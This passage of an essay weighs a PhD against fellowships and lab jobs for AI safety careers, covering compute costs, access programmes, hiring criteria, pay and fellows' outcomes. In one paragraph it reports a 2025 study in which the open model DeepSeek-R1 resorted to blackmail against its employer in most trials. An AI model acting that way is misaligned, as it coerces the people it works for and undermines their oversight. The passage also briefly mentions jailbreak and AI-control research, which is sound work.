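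- 12.4% didn't depend on experiments with AI models at all.
- 52.0% needed only models well behind the best.
- 32.9% benefited from stronger models, though weaker ones also showed the main result.
- 2.7%, or 13 papers, needed the most capable models.

All 43 theory papers fell into the first two groups, as did 86.5% of the 104 interpretability papers. Stronger models helped with most of the work on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Safeguards against sabotage are hard to test on a model too weak to attempt it, and research on controlling models that might be working against their users had the largest share of papers needing the best models, at 8.9%.

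These figures probably make students' position look better than it is, because the analysis covers published work and so misses projects that people outside the labs dropped because they couldn't run them. Jan Wehner wrote in the comments on *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* that he regularly gave up on ideas because he lacked the computing power. The scoring is also rough. When the analysis's author scored ten papers by hand, the language model's scores matched on five, though none of the mismatches involved the 2.7% group.

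| Research | What the student needs | Within reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematics and small worked examples | Yes |
| Interpretability | An open-weight model and one to eight GPUs | Yes, on open models |
| Evaluating or red teaming released models | Paid API access | Yes, but long tasks are expensive |
| Fine-tuning experiments | An open-weight model, with GPUs or credits | Yes, at small and medium scale |
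| Controlling untrusted models | A model able to get around weak safeguards | Partly |
| Training near the frontier | Thousands of GPUs | No |
| Studying unreleased models | A company's permission | Only with the company |

Stephen Casper's 2024 work on latent adversarial training shows what researchers can do on a small budget. The method disturbs a model's activations during training so that the model learns to avoid failures nobody has foreseen. He and his co-authors tested it on an image classifier, a text classifier and a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, none close to the best AI of the time. By contrast, OpenAI used its then-unreleased o1 model in its work on teaching models to reason about safety rules, so no student outside the company could have done that work.

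The cost of an evaluation depends mostly on how much text the model processes. Suppose a student asks 1,000 questions five times each, every answer is 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and the model's provider charges $10 per million tokens. That comes to $100 for each model tested. Running an AI agent five times on each of 100 long tasks, at 2 million tokens per run, would cost $10,000 at the same price.

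### What better open models change

Stronger open-weight models let students look inside systems that behave in worrying ways. In a 2025 Anthropic study of whether AI agents would act against their employers, the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario. A student can download that model and study what happens inside it before it writes a threat, whereas with a closed model they could study only the output.

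The size of the best open models is increasingly the obstacle. Each parameter takes two bytes at the usual precision, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes of memory and fits on a desktop GPU that cost about $1,300 in 2024. Four A100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold at most 160 billion parameters, with no memory left for computation. A trillion-parameter model would need 25 A100s. Storing the parameters at lower precision cuts the memory needed severalfold, but may slightly change the behaviour the student is studying.

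Students can fine-tune larger models on someone else's machines. Thinking Machines released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that customers can fine-tune it through Tinker, the company's training service. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati introduces Tinker* explained that the service spares researchers from managing the hardware. Tinker is better suited to experiments on how training changes a model than to interpretability research, which also needs access to the model's activations.

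Better open models also create research questions. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, Thinking Machines asks for work on safeguards that survive when someone fine-tunes a model to remove them. It also suggests training a model in defensive computer security and measuring how much this helps attackers. Another of its questions is whether small, cheap experiments can predict how safety problems grow with scale, which particularly suits students with small budgets.

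A result from an open model may not hold for a lab's newest one. Students can find an effect in an open model, work out its cause there, and then check through an API whether closed models behave the same way. In the analysis of safety papers, 72% of the most cited papers used both kinds of model, compared with 64% of the whole set.

### Do labs use what students produce?

Wehner thinks most academic papers have no effect outside universities, but he gives no figures, and nobody seems to have measured how often labs adopt academic safety work.

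The indirect evidence partly supports him. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which counts technical safety work as governance, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this research than any of the major American universities it tracked. *What holds AI safety together?* mapped co-authorship across 200 safety papers. It found that frontier labs were "surprisingly insular", while universities were the most central institutions and a small group of people with several affiliations connected the network. Many of these people had moved between universities and companies mid-career, so some academic ideas probably reach labs when the labs hire the people who had them.

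But citations show what other researchers read, which isn't the same as what a lab uses. A more direct test would be to take a few hundred academic safety papers and check how many appear in the labs' technical reports and safety documents. This would miss borrowing that the labs don't acknowledge, but it would give a minimum for how many of the papers they use.

One method that labs certainly did adopt is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which the Stanford PhD students Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma and Eric Mitchell published with their advisors in 2023. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard approach at the time, trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then pushed the main model towards answers that the second one scored highly. DPO leaves out the second model and trains directly on each pair by minimising:

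loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l)) ] )

Here *w* is the answer the person preferred and *l* the one they rejected. The model in training assigns them probabilities p(w) and p(l), and the original model assigned them p₀(w) and p₀(l). The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles p(w) and halves p(l), the loss falls to 0.22 with β set to 1.

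The students' largest experiments used models with about 6 billion parameters. A year later Meta used DPO to train Llama 3, and reported that for large models DPO needed less computing than a leading reinforcement learning method and produced models that followed instructions better. Wehner describes the same path in his comments, saying that academics show an idea works on a small model, then depend on someone with a larger budget to like it.

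DPO is a favourable case, though. It saved companies money, and it trains a model towards whatever its developers' raters prefer, which may or may not be safe. Companies have much less reason to adopt a method that makes a model safer but slower or more expensive.

Thinking Machines' grant announcement shows a weaker influence on work that is only about safety. Its suggested reading includes a 2026 paper led by Casper on managing the risks of open-weight models. This doesn't show that the company changed its own models, but a researcher who began as a student has helped shape the outside research it funds.

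### Getting computing and model access from elsewhere

Students whose fellowship or advisor can't cover the costs can apply to several schemes. The table draws on Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and the announcement of general research grants in Thinking Machines' *Tinker*. It also includes the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), the American public programme that gives researchers time on government and donated computers. The NAIRR details come from Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells grant-writing software.

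| Scheme | What it provides | Timing | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher access | $1,000 in API credits | Review on the first Monday of each month | Public models only, no fine-tuning |
| OpenAI researcher access | Up to $1,000 in API credits for 12 months | Review every three months | Public models only |
| Thinking Machines research grants | From $5,000 in fine-tuning credits | Rolling | Open-weight models |
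| Thinking Machines safety grants | Up to $50,000 in fine-tuning credits | See the call | Safety research on open-weight models |
| NAIRR | Computing time for about 3 or 12 months | Requests by the 15th of each month | Researchers based in the US, results public |

The API credits would cover the simple evaluation in the earlier example but not the one with agents. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and doesn't reply to applicants it rejects, so it's risky to plan a thesis chapter around getting the credits. Students who change university can't take their OpenAI credits with them.

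Red teaming carries an extra risk because neither company exempts researchers from its usage rules. A student trying to make a model produce dangerous answers looks much like a malicious customer and could lose the account halfway through a project. Anthropic can make exceptions for people who work closely with one of its employees, so a contact there may help more than the credits. Students working on jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) can also apply to Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

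In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger offer of free access to ChatGPT for 100,000 researchers in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). The program starts with 10,000 users at a limited number of universities, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026). ChatGPT may help a student write code or search the literature, but running thousands of controlled tests on a model usually requires the API.

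NAIRR is the best option for American students who need GPUs. A PhD student can apply directly with a three-page request and a letter from their advisor. In September 2026, NSF announced a permanent operations centre for the programme, so it looks more secure than it did. It is still small for a whole country, having supported about 900 teams in its first two and a half years. A separate NSF programme, ACCESS, offers time on university supercomputers and approves small requests quickly, but Allen and Taufer note that its current funding ends in 2027.

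Outside the US, access to computing power varies by country. Switzerland has planned a shared system of 10,000 H100 GPUs for its universities, and British research groups can apply for time on Isambard-AI, the national supercomputer in Bristol.

### What an internship costs

A student who interns on a lab's safety team may get to use the company's computers and unreleased models. Students have few other ways to study those models. Anthropic, for example, reserves its nonpublic models for a small number of testing partnerships.

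In return, students lose some control over the work. Interns normally sign a confidentiality agreement, the company usually owns what they produce, and it reviews papers before publication. It can delay a paper, ask for details to be removed, or refuse permission to publish. This matters more to a PhD student than to an employee, because a student needs publications to graduate and a thesis is a public document. NAIRR, by contrast, requires its users to publish.

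Before an internship, students should settle in writing whether the work can go in the thesis, how long the company's review takes, and whether they can keep using the model afterwards. The last point is easy to overlook, but reviewers often ask for another experiment months after a paper is submitted, when the intern may be back at university with four GPUs and no access to the model.

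## Can you get a safety research job without a PhD?

You can get most technical safety jobs outside universities without a PhD. Frontier labs usually accept equivalent experience instead, and some ask only for a bachelor's degree. That experience is hard to get because safety organisations have few senior people to train beginners. Short research programmes exist largely to provide this experience, but the best known of them now rejects about 95% of applicants.

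### What the frontier labs ask for

Labs advertise two main kinds of research job. Research engineers mostly build and run experiments, while research scientists also decide which experiments are worth running. Google DeepMind uses separate titles for the two. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) posting requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, three years in software or machine learning, and some experience working with research teams. Its *Research Scientist, Alignment* posting requires a PhD in a technical field or equivalent practical experience.

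A job's title doesn't always predict the degree it requires, though. The degree requirement for Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Frontier Safety Loss of Control, DeepMind* (2026) is a bachelor's, but candidates must also have worked in a frontier AI research and development environment. Few people outside the labs have done that, so a new graduate would probably find it harder to qualify for this job than for the one that requires a PhD.

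Anthropic combines the research engineer and research scientist roles in one post, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Candidates don't need "formal certifications or education credentials", though the company still requires a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. It looks for significant engineering experience and some involvement in empirical AI research. For another alignment post, Anthropic asks for a master's, a PhD or equivalent experience, so the wording of the requirements varies even within one lab.

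Candidates for OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* role need a PhD or equivalent research experience. For its *Researcher* role in robustness and safety training, OpenAI accepts a PhD "or other degree" but wants at least four years of experience in AI safety. Someone who did a PhD on safety might already have that experience, while someone without one would need four years of safety jobs.

Job advertisements don't show who gets hired. A lab could accept applicants with only a bachelor's degree and still fill most of its posts with PhDs. Nobody seems to have published a count of safety staff by highest degree, at the labs or at any other employer.

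### How safety employers choose people

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. Many of the technical organisations said they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, so they hire people who need little supervision. The evidence they trust most is having worked with a candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague they know, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. One complaint about academic references was that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

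MATS runs fellowships, so it has an interest in finding that employers value fellowship references. It also describes the report as a synthesis of impressions. Still, an organisation that can't spare anyone to supervise a weak hire has good reason to prefer candidates whose references it trusts.

A PhD can provide that reference if the advisor is known in the safety community. A student whose advisor works on something else would benefit from doing at least one project with an outside safety researcher, since a letter from the advisor alone may not help much.

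Safety nonprofits hire many people from fellowships. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine safety and governance fellowships and found that most of those still in the field worked at nonprofits. METR, Redwood, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, provide mentors to the MATS fellowship, so a fellow without a doctorate can get a reference from someone at one of these employers. Government institutes may also have nationality rules or security checks that apply whatever degree an applicant has.

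Labs also hire people to build safety methods into their products. These jobs require senior software engineering skills, and labs fill them largely from their existing engineers, so neither a PhD nor a fellowship helps much in getting one.

The employers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and most of the technical organisations thought that people who come up with new research approaches would become more valuable. The employers also complained that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently. A thesis is long enough to show that, so a PhD may count for more in future, at least if the ideas were the student's own.

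### The short research programmes

The two largest options for technical applicants differ mainly in who runs them. MATS is a nonprofit with mentors from many organisations, whereas the mentors in Anthropic's programme are its own researchers. The table uses the current terms from MATS, its call for applications and Anthropic.

| | MATS, winter 2027 | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, then 6 to 12 more months for most fellows | 4 months |
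| Pay | $19,200, plus housing, meals and travel | Set out in each round's job advertisement |
| Computing budget | Up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 on technical tracks | About $15,000 a month |
| PhD needed? | No | No |
| Selectivity | About 120 offers from 2,200 applicants in summer 2026 | Not published |
| Reported outcomes | 75% of pre-2026 alumni work in the field | Over 65% published; over 35% joined Anthropic |

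Both programmes offer far more computing than most students get. Anthropic's programme budgets about $60,000 for computing over four months, whereas the Buterin fellowship paid $10,000 a year for all research costs.

MATS is harder to get into than an average computing PhD. About 5% of applicants got an offer in summer 2026, compared with about 11 offers per 100 PhD applications. The first application stage takes a few hours and includes two long answers and a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants for experimental research may then take a coding test of three to five hours and an assessment of research taste, before mentors interview and rank them. MATS welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience, and rejected applicants can apply again.

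The extension makes MATS a more serious alternative to a PhD than a 12-week programme would be on its own. Over 80% of fellows continue for 6 to 12 months, with mentorship and funding, according to the MATS call for autumn 2026. This partly answers the commenters under Gleave's essay who wondered how often mentoring continues after the programme. According to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, the extension pays $7,680 a month for living costs and housing. At that rate, someone who did the winter programme and a full year's extension would receive about $111,000 over 15 months, plus free housing for the first three.

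Anthropic's fellows have less freedom than most PhD students. They choose from projects that Anthropic researchers pitch to fit the company's priorities, then shape the project with a mentor. Fellows have worked on Anthropic's 2025 blackmail study and a tool for tracing the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. Another fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks from only a few example attacks, which became a key part of the safeguards on Anthropic's models.

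### How much do the programmes cause?

The outcome figures depend on who replied and what counted as success. In its 2024 survey, MATS heard from 72 alumni, 46% of those it asked. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, with 49% working or interning at an organisation and 29% working independently, often living on grants or savings. The share among everyone asked would be about 36% if none of the alumni who didn't reply were working on alignment, and about 90% if all of them were.

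The share of alumni that MATS reports as working directly in AI safety or security has also fallen, from 80% in its call for summer 2026 to 75% now. The earlier figure covered only alumni who finished before 2025, while the current one includes the 2025 classes, whose members have had less time to find jobs. Clay found about 80% across the nine fellowships, but had no formal definition of working in AI safety and calls the result preliminary. LinkedIn profiles also miss people who never listed the fellowship, and they may be the ones who left the field.

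A table in an unsigned analysis of a 2025 MATS survey lists 50% to 100% of respondents from each class as working at frontier labs. These high shares are unreliable because replying was optional, some classes had fewer than ten respondents, and the accompanying text gives lower figures than the table for work at safety organisations.

Even accurate figures wouldn't show how much the programmes changed people's careers. Suppose 300 of MATS's 2,200 applicants would have found safety work anyway. If MATS selected well and gave 90 of its 120 places to people in that group, it could report that 75% of its alumni work in the field without having changed anyone's career.

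MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the program's scores for applicants to its experimental tracks in summer 2026 predicted reasonably well which applicants mentors would want. But among 87 people who did a take-home task designed by Anthropic, the scores had almost no relation to the results (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). Nearly all of these people had already scored highly, which would hide much of any real relationship.

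In the 2024 survey, 78% of alumni thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, though the most common kind of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong. One said that Apollo Research, now a well-known safety nonprofit, would not exist without the programme. Others were less sure of its benefit, including an engineer who thought they might have improved more by staying in an ordinary machine learning job.

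In the 2025 survey, 32 people said MATS had helped by improving their skills, 30 by strengthening their résumé, 24 through connections and 21 through a mentor's reference. A programme that mainly proves applicants' ability to employers can still be well worth doing for them, though it matters more to a funder whether they would have found a job in safety anyway.

The same problem is more serious for Anthropic's hiring rate. Anthropic hired over 35% of its more than 200 fellows, or at least 70 people. It had selected them for the programme and watched them work for four months before hiring them. A fellowship like this is partly a long job interview, so you would expect a high hiring rate even if the fellows learned little.

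MATS may soon have better evidence. According to its *Impact Analyst* advertisement, it was recruiting someone to build up its data on what fellows do next. It also has a waiting list, so it could compare applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one, as Open Philanthropy could for its fellowship.

### How many fellows have a PhD, or go on to do one?

In the 2024 MATS survey of fellows from its early classes, 40% of respondents had a bachelor's as their highest degree, 40% had a master's and 20% had a PhD. Anthropic hasn't published an equivalent breakdown.

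MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the share of applicants with doctoral-level education as 20% in the sixth class, rising to 28% in the ninth. The share then falls to 8% for summer 2026, but the four education levels for that class add up to only 75%, so the fall may come from missing data. It is also unclear whether "doctoral" includes people still working on a PhD.

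Nobody seems to have counted how many fellows were doing a PhD at the time or started one afterwards, but there are examples of both. One alum was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research that came out of MATS. Another had gone back to a PhD at Imperial and was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a thesis project. A third was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic.

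Current PhD students have to agree the time away with their advisor. One alumnus said that leaving for a while to do something unrelated to the thesis had slightly harmed their relationship with their advisor. People who haven't started a PhD have an easier time, and the program's dates can help their PhD applications. The autumn 2026 class finishes on 4 December, so a mentor who has supervised someone for ten weeks can write a reference before the mid-December deadlines at many American departments.

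### Anthropic's fellowships for experts

In October 2026 Anthropic announced two more fellowships with a different purpose. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law*, both run from 12 January to 8 May 2027 and pay $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months. Applicants must already have permission to work in the United States, because Anthropic won't sponsor visas.

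The STEM Fellowship, for scientists and engineers, requires a PhD and several years of experience, such as a postdoc or a faculty job. The Conceptual Reasoning Fellowship covers philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Its applicants must have a PhD, be finishing one, or have equivalent research experience, so a governance student finishing a PhD could apply.

Anthropic required less in the spring, when it advertised the first round of the STEM programme to people who had a PhD, were completing one or had equivalent research experience, at about $3,800 a week. The new pay is roughly $6,000 to $10,000 a week. One likely reason for the change is that the first fellows proved useful. Business Today reported that Anthropic now uses tests and datasets made by more than 20 of them in training Claude and measuring its scientific ability.

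The new fellows will do the same kind of work. Scientists will look for places where Claude falls short of an expert and build tests and datasets around them. The philosophers, economists and lawyers will do this for questions that have no single checkable answer, such as the costs and benefits of a regulation.

These fellowships are therefore good evidence that a lab will pay well for doctoral expertise, but weak evidence of demand for safety training. A physicist who has never thought about AI risk could be an ideal STEM Fellow, and the work makes Claude more capable. Some conceptual projects involve AI policy, which is closer to governance research, but the aim is still to improve the model. A student who wants a job reducing AI risk shouldn't count these posts among their prospects. A Buterin fellow bound by the newer terms might also have to give half their pay to charity if they took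 one of these posts soon after graduating.

### Where the doctorate still counts

Universities are the employers most likely to require a PhD. A postdoc requires one by definition, and a professorship in computer science, politics or philosophy almost always does. Law schools are a partial exception, because many of their professors have a law degree and no PhD. Universities also employ research assistants and engineers without doctorates, but those jobs rarely lead to a permanent academic post. The argument for a PhD is stronger than the small number of academic jobs might suggest, because the field's shortage of safety advisors can only shrink if more people take the academic route.

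A doctorate can raise the starting grade for government jobs. US federal hiring rules, for example, let a PhD substitute for work experience at some levels. For policy jobs, though, practical knowledge of government seems scarcer than degrees. The employers MATS interviewed said that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how policy gets made. They thought people learned this mainly through mentorships and internships in government. MATS did fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, so this finding is weaker than the one about technical references.

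Research posts in governance are more academic. Candidates for Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research, DeepMind* (2026) need a PhD in a subject such as politics, philosophy, economics or law, or equivalent practical experience. They also need two years of research in AI or machine learning and two years of research in an area such as law or political institutions, so a politics PhD without any AI research would not be enough.

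Governance also has its own fellowships, including ones at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and ERA. Clay found 13 people who had done both. A fifth of ERA's alumni did another fellowship afterwards, compared with 7% of MATS alumni. Either ERA takes people at an earlier stage or its alumni have more trouble finding a permanent job. A PhD would spare someone struggling to find a permanent job from applying for a new placement every few months, and would leave time to work in government partway through.

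A PhD without any government experience is probably poor preparation for a governance student who wants to write policy. A student who wants to do research, at a university or a lab, has a much better reason to finish the degree.

### What a student gives up in pay

For someone who could already work at a lab, the largest cost of a PhD is the salary they give up. The table compares the yearly base pay in three current job advertisements with a $40,000 stipend, the amount the Buterin and Open Phil fellowships paid. Many ordinary stipends are lower. The last column multiplies the difference by 5.7 years, the median time to complete a computer science PhD in the US.

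| Post in the US | Advertised base pay | Pay forgone over a PhD |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind safety research engineer | $174,000–253,000 | $0.8–1.2 million |
| OpenAI alignment researcher | $250,000–445,000 | $1.2–2.3 million |
| Anthropic alignment engineer or scientist | $350,000–500,000 | $1.8–2.6 million |

These figures are before tax and leave out company shares, which could be worth a great deal or nothing. They also apply only to someone who could get the job now. Google DeepMind asks for three years of experience even for the lowest-paid of the three jobs, so a new graduate who chooses a PhD over an ordinary first job gives up much less pay. The full loss applies mainly to experienced engineers and students who already have an offer.

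Higher pay after a PhD could make up for some of the lost salary, but the increase would have to be considerable. If a PhD added $100,000 a year, someone who gave up the lowest Google DeepMind salary would need almost eight years to catch up, and someone who gave up the lowest Anthropic salary nearly 18. Anthropic advertises the same pay range for its alignment post whatever degree the candidate has.

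Students can narrow the pay gap with summer work. A PhD student on Anthropic's first STEM programme would have earned about $49,000 in three months, more than the yearly stipend. Few summer placements pay that much, and some funders and universities limit outside work, so students should check the rules first.

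## Where do PhD graduates in AI safety end up?

About six in ten new AI PhDs in North America go to work for a company, and about three in ten stay in universities. Nobody seems to keep comparable figures for AI safety, because the surveys don't treat it as a separate subject. The closest substitute is to track people who won safety fellowships. Of the ten fellows whose work is easiest to confirm, five hold a faculty post or lead a research group, and five, not all of them the same people, clearly work on safety.

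### AI and computing PhDs in general

The Computing Research Association asks computing departments each year what their new PhDs went on to do. These figures from its 2025 survey cover people who earned a doctorate at an American university in 2024–25.

| First job | Graduates | Share of those with a known job |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 935 | 61.7% |
| Academia | 488 | 32.2% |
| Government | 44 | 2.9% |
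| Other or self-employed | 37 | 2.4% |
| Unemployed | 11 | 0.7% |
| Unknown | 578 | – |

The departments didn't know what had happened to 578 of their graduates, more than a quarter of the total. Industry's true share could therefore be anywhere from 45%, if none of them took a company job, to 72%, if all of them did.

Industry's share has gone up and down since 2020 without much of a trend. At the 63 departments the association follows every year, it was 60.4% in 2020, 63.1% in 2022, 54.8% in 2024 and 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025.

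Most graduates also stay in the United States. About 93% of computing graduates whose location their departments knew took a job there, even though half of the 2025 computer science doctorates went to people who weren't US residents. Foreign students who hope to work at an American lab or nonprofit have therefore usually managed to stay, although that record mostly predates the recent trouble with visas.

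Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) uses the same survey to follow graduates in the US and Canada who specialised in AI. The numbers below come from its *AI Index Report 2026*, except the government column and the shares, which are calculated from the report's totals.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
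| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 67% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The table leaves out graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other work. With them included, 62.75% of the 2024 graduates went to industry, 31.59% to academia and 1.96% to government.

New AI PhDs split evenly between companies and universities in 2010, but by 2022 more than three in four joined companies. The 2024 class had 80 more people than the 2022 class, and 66 of the additional graduates went into academia. Industry's share fell by 12 percentage points over those two years, while the number joining companies stayed flat. Stanford HAI's web summary, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), mistakenly describes the share as flat.

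Stanford HAI sees this as a challenge to the idea of an academic "brain drain", which goes a bit far. Academic jobs for new PhDs include many temporary postdocs, and new graduates who stay don't replace the senior professors who have left for the labs. The swing may also be over already. The AI figures stop at 2024, the year industry's share of all computing PhDs hit its low point before recovering.

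Other counts of AI PhDs use much wider definitions. Fortune reported that 4,854 people earned "AI-relevant" doctorates in mathematics and computer science in 2022, whereas Stanford HAI counted 362. Fortune's figure for the share taking private-sector jobs, 70% in 2023, is fairly close to Stanford HAI's.

### What the surveys miss about safety

The survey's categories don't suit safety careers. There is no row for nonprofits, so a graduate who joins METR or Redwood is presumably counted under "industry" or "other". This is a large gap, since Clay counted former safety fellows and found that most of those still in the field worked at nonprofits. The "industry" row also combines jobs on a frontier lab's alignment team with jobs at a bank. The survey records only a graduate's first job, so a postdoc who joins Anthropic a year later is still counted as an academic.

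The survey collects its answers from departments, and some don't reply. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the survey's average response rate at 73% for American institutions. The government's Survey of Earned Doctorates goes directly to graduates, and more than 90% of them respond.

Governance graduates are even harder to track, because the Computing Research Association doesn't survey departments of politics, law or philosophy. The Future of Life Institute chose its first governance PhD fellows in 2025, so it's too early to learn much from their careers. Very few technical graduates seem to go into government. If the roughly 75 safety places a year in the earlier middle estimate led to the same jobs as AI PhDs in general, only one or two graduates a year would go into government, while several countries are trying to staff institutes that test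 AI models.

Departments could help by publishing what their own students do next. Berkeley's AI lab already publishes a yearly showcase of its new PhDs. This year's lists AI safety among the graduates' fields, and faculty and postdoctoral positions among their destinations (BAIR, 2026). Reviewing several years of similar showcases at the universities with the most safety advisors would pick up safety students who never held a fellowship, who are probably the majority.

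### Following 24 safety fellows

Fellows are easier to follow because their funders published their names. The group followed here consists of the first and last classes of the Open Phil AI Fellowship and the first two classes of Buterin PhD fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* lists seven fellows, and its 2022 page lists eleven. The Future of Life Institute chose eight Buterin fellows in 2022 and three in 2023. Five people won both awards in 2022, so the 29 awards went to 24 people.

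These are the ten graduates whose positions are clear from their own web pages or those of an employer or funder. Years in brackets mark the older pages.

| Fellow | Award | Post | Works on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | Open Phil 2018 | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Yes |
| Ruth Fong | Open Phil 2018 | Lecturer, Princeton | Partly |
| Chris Maddison | Open Phil 2018 | Assistant professor, Toronto, on leave | No |
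| Jon Gauthier | Open Phil 2018 | Postdoc, University of California, San Francisco | No |
| Felix Berkenkamp | Open Phil 2018 | Research scientist, Bosch (2024) | Partly |
| Michael Janner | Open Phil 2018 | Researcher, OpenAI (2025) | No |
| Adam Gleave | Open Phil 2022 | Head of the nonprofit FAR.AI | Yes |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Open Phil 2022 | Group leader, ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Yes |
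| Zhijing Jin | Both, 2022 | Assistant professor, Toronto | Yes |
| Yawen Duan | Buterin 2023 | PhD student, Oxford | Yes |

The table lists three assistant professors, one lecturer, one research group leader, one postdoc, one person at a frontier lab, one at another company, one at a nonprofit and one still studying. None of them works for a government. Five work on safety, two do so partly and three don't.

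The other 14 are missing because the fellowship pages mostly still list them at the university where they held the award, which is little evidence of where they are now. Some may still be students. Three of the 2022 Open Phil fellows were about to start their PhDs, and at the median American pace someone who started that autumn would finish in mid-2028. Others have very likely joined companies. Noam Brown, the poker researcher in the 2018 class, went to OpenAI in 2023 and would count as a second lab researcher if he is still there.

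The gaps also almost certainly make the table overstate how many of the 24 stayed in academia. Universities publish staff directories and frontier labs generally don't, so professors are much easier to find than lab employees. The two funders could fill the gaps by sending 14 emails.

Only the 2018 class is old enough and complete enough to say much about. Four of its seven members work in universities, compared with about a third of new computing PhDs. That difference could be due to chance, since seven people picked at random from the graduates counted by the Computing Research Association would include four or more academics about 16% of the time.

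These seven people were also highly selected. Open Philanthropy picked them from more than 180 applicants, and several already had outstanding records. Maddison had won a best paper award at a leading machine learning conference in 2014 and helped to start the project behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top Go players. Raghunathan also held a Google PhD fellowship. People like this could probably have become professors whoever paid their stipends. Comparing them with the rejected applicants would be fairer, but nobody seems to have published where those applicants went.

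### Who still works on safety

Three of the seven profiles from 2018, those of Raghunathan, Berkenkamp and Fong, described research on making AI systems safe, reliable or understandable. All three now work on something like safety, and none of the other three 2018 fellows in the table has moved into it.

That fits the suspicion that the early fellowship funded interests people already had, though six people are too few to confirm it. Gauthier wrote at the time that the award would support work on more interpretable and robust language systems and discussion of AI's risks, and his recent papers are about how people recognise words. Open Philanthropy said it was looking for people who wanted the long-term impacts of AI to be a central focus of their research, and by that standard the first class was a mixed success at best.

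The labels in the table also depend on what counts as safety. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds Raghunathan through an early-career fellowship, lists her project under "AI safety and security" in its *Community Perspective*. She studies why machine learning systems fail when conditions differ slightly from those in training, as when a self-driving car meets an unexpected construction zone. The Future of Life Institute's rules, however, would not automatically accept work on preventing car crashes.

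Her more recent work is closer to what most safety researchers worry about. Schmidt Sciences' *When AI Leaves the Lab, What Can We Trust?* describes papers in which she found that AI systems can become less reliable in practice even as their benchmark scores improve. Open Philanthropy, which funded her as a student, also helps to fund her research group, according to *Aditi Raghunathan*, her speaker page at the machine learning conference ICLR. She appears in neither of the two directories of possible safety advisors, which is one more reason to think those lists are incomplete.

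The two people classed as "partly" work on subjects that overlap with safety. Ruth Fong's Princeton University page describes research on understanding AI models after training and designing models that people can interpret, as well as teaching introductory courses. Felix Berkenkamp's Bosch page lists among his fields safe exploration, which means keeping a system within safe limits while it learns by trial and error. He was already working on this in Zurich in 2018.

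### Four careers

Jin is the clearest example of a fellow who now trains others. As a student at the Max Planck Institute and ETH Zurich, Jin used causal inference, a set of methods for separating causes from correlations, to make language models more robust and easier to explain. About four years after the award, Jin has a lab in Toronto. The Future of Life Institute lists 11 of the lab's papers. Ten of them have a first author other than Jin, eight different people in all, and the first author has usually done most of the work.

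Some of the eight may not be Jin's PhD students, and some of the papers came out before Jin's Toronto job. Still, one 2022 fellowship has led to a group where several new researchers are publishing, at least partly on safety. Fellows who take research jobs elsewhere don't usually have that effect.

Gleave instead co-founded FAR.AI, which now pays other people to do alignment research, including some who trained in quite different subjects. He was in the fifth year of his PhD at Berkeley when the fellowship began. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* says he had shown that AI players can have strange weaknesses that let an opponent make them fail while appearing to behave almost at random. He was also checking whether systems that beat humans at a narrow task had the same problem.

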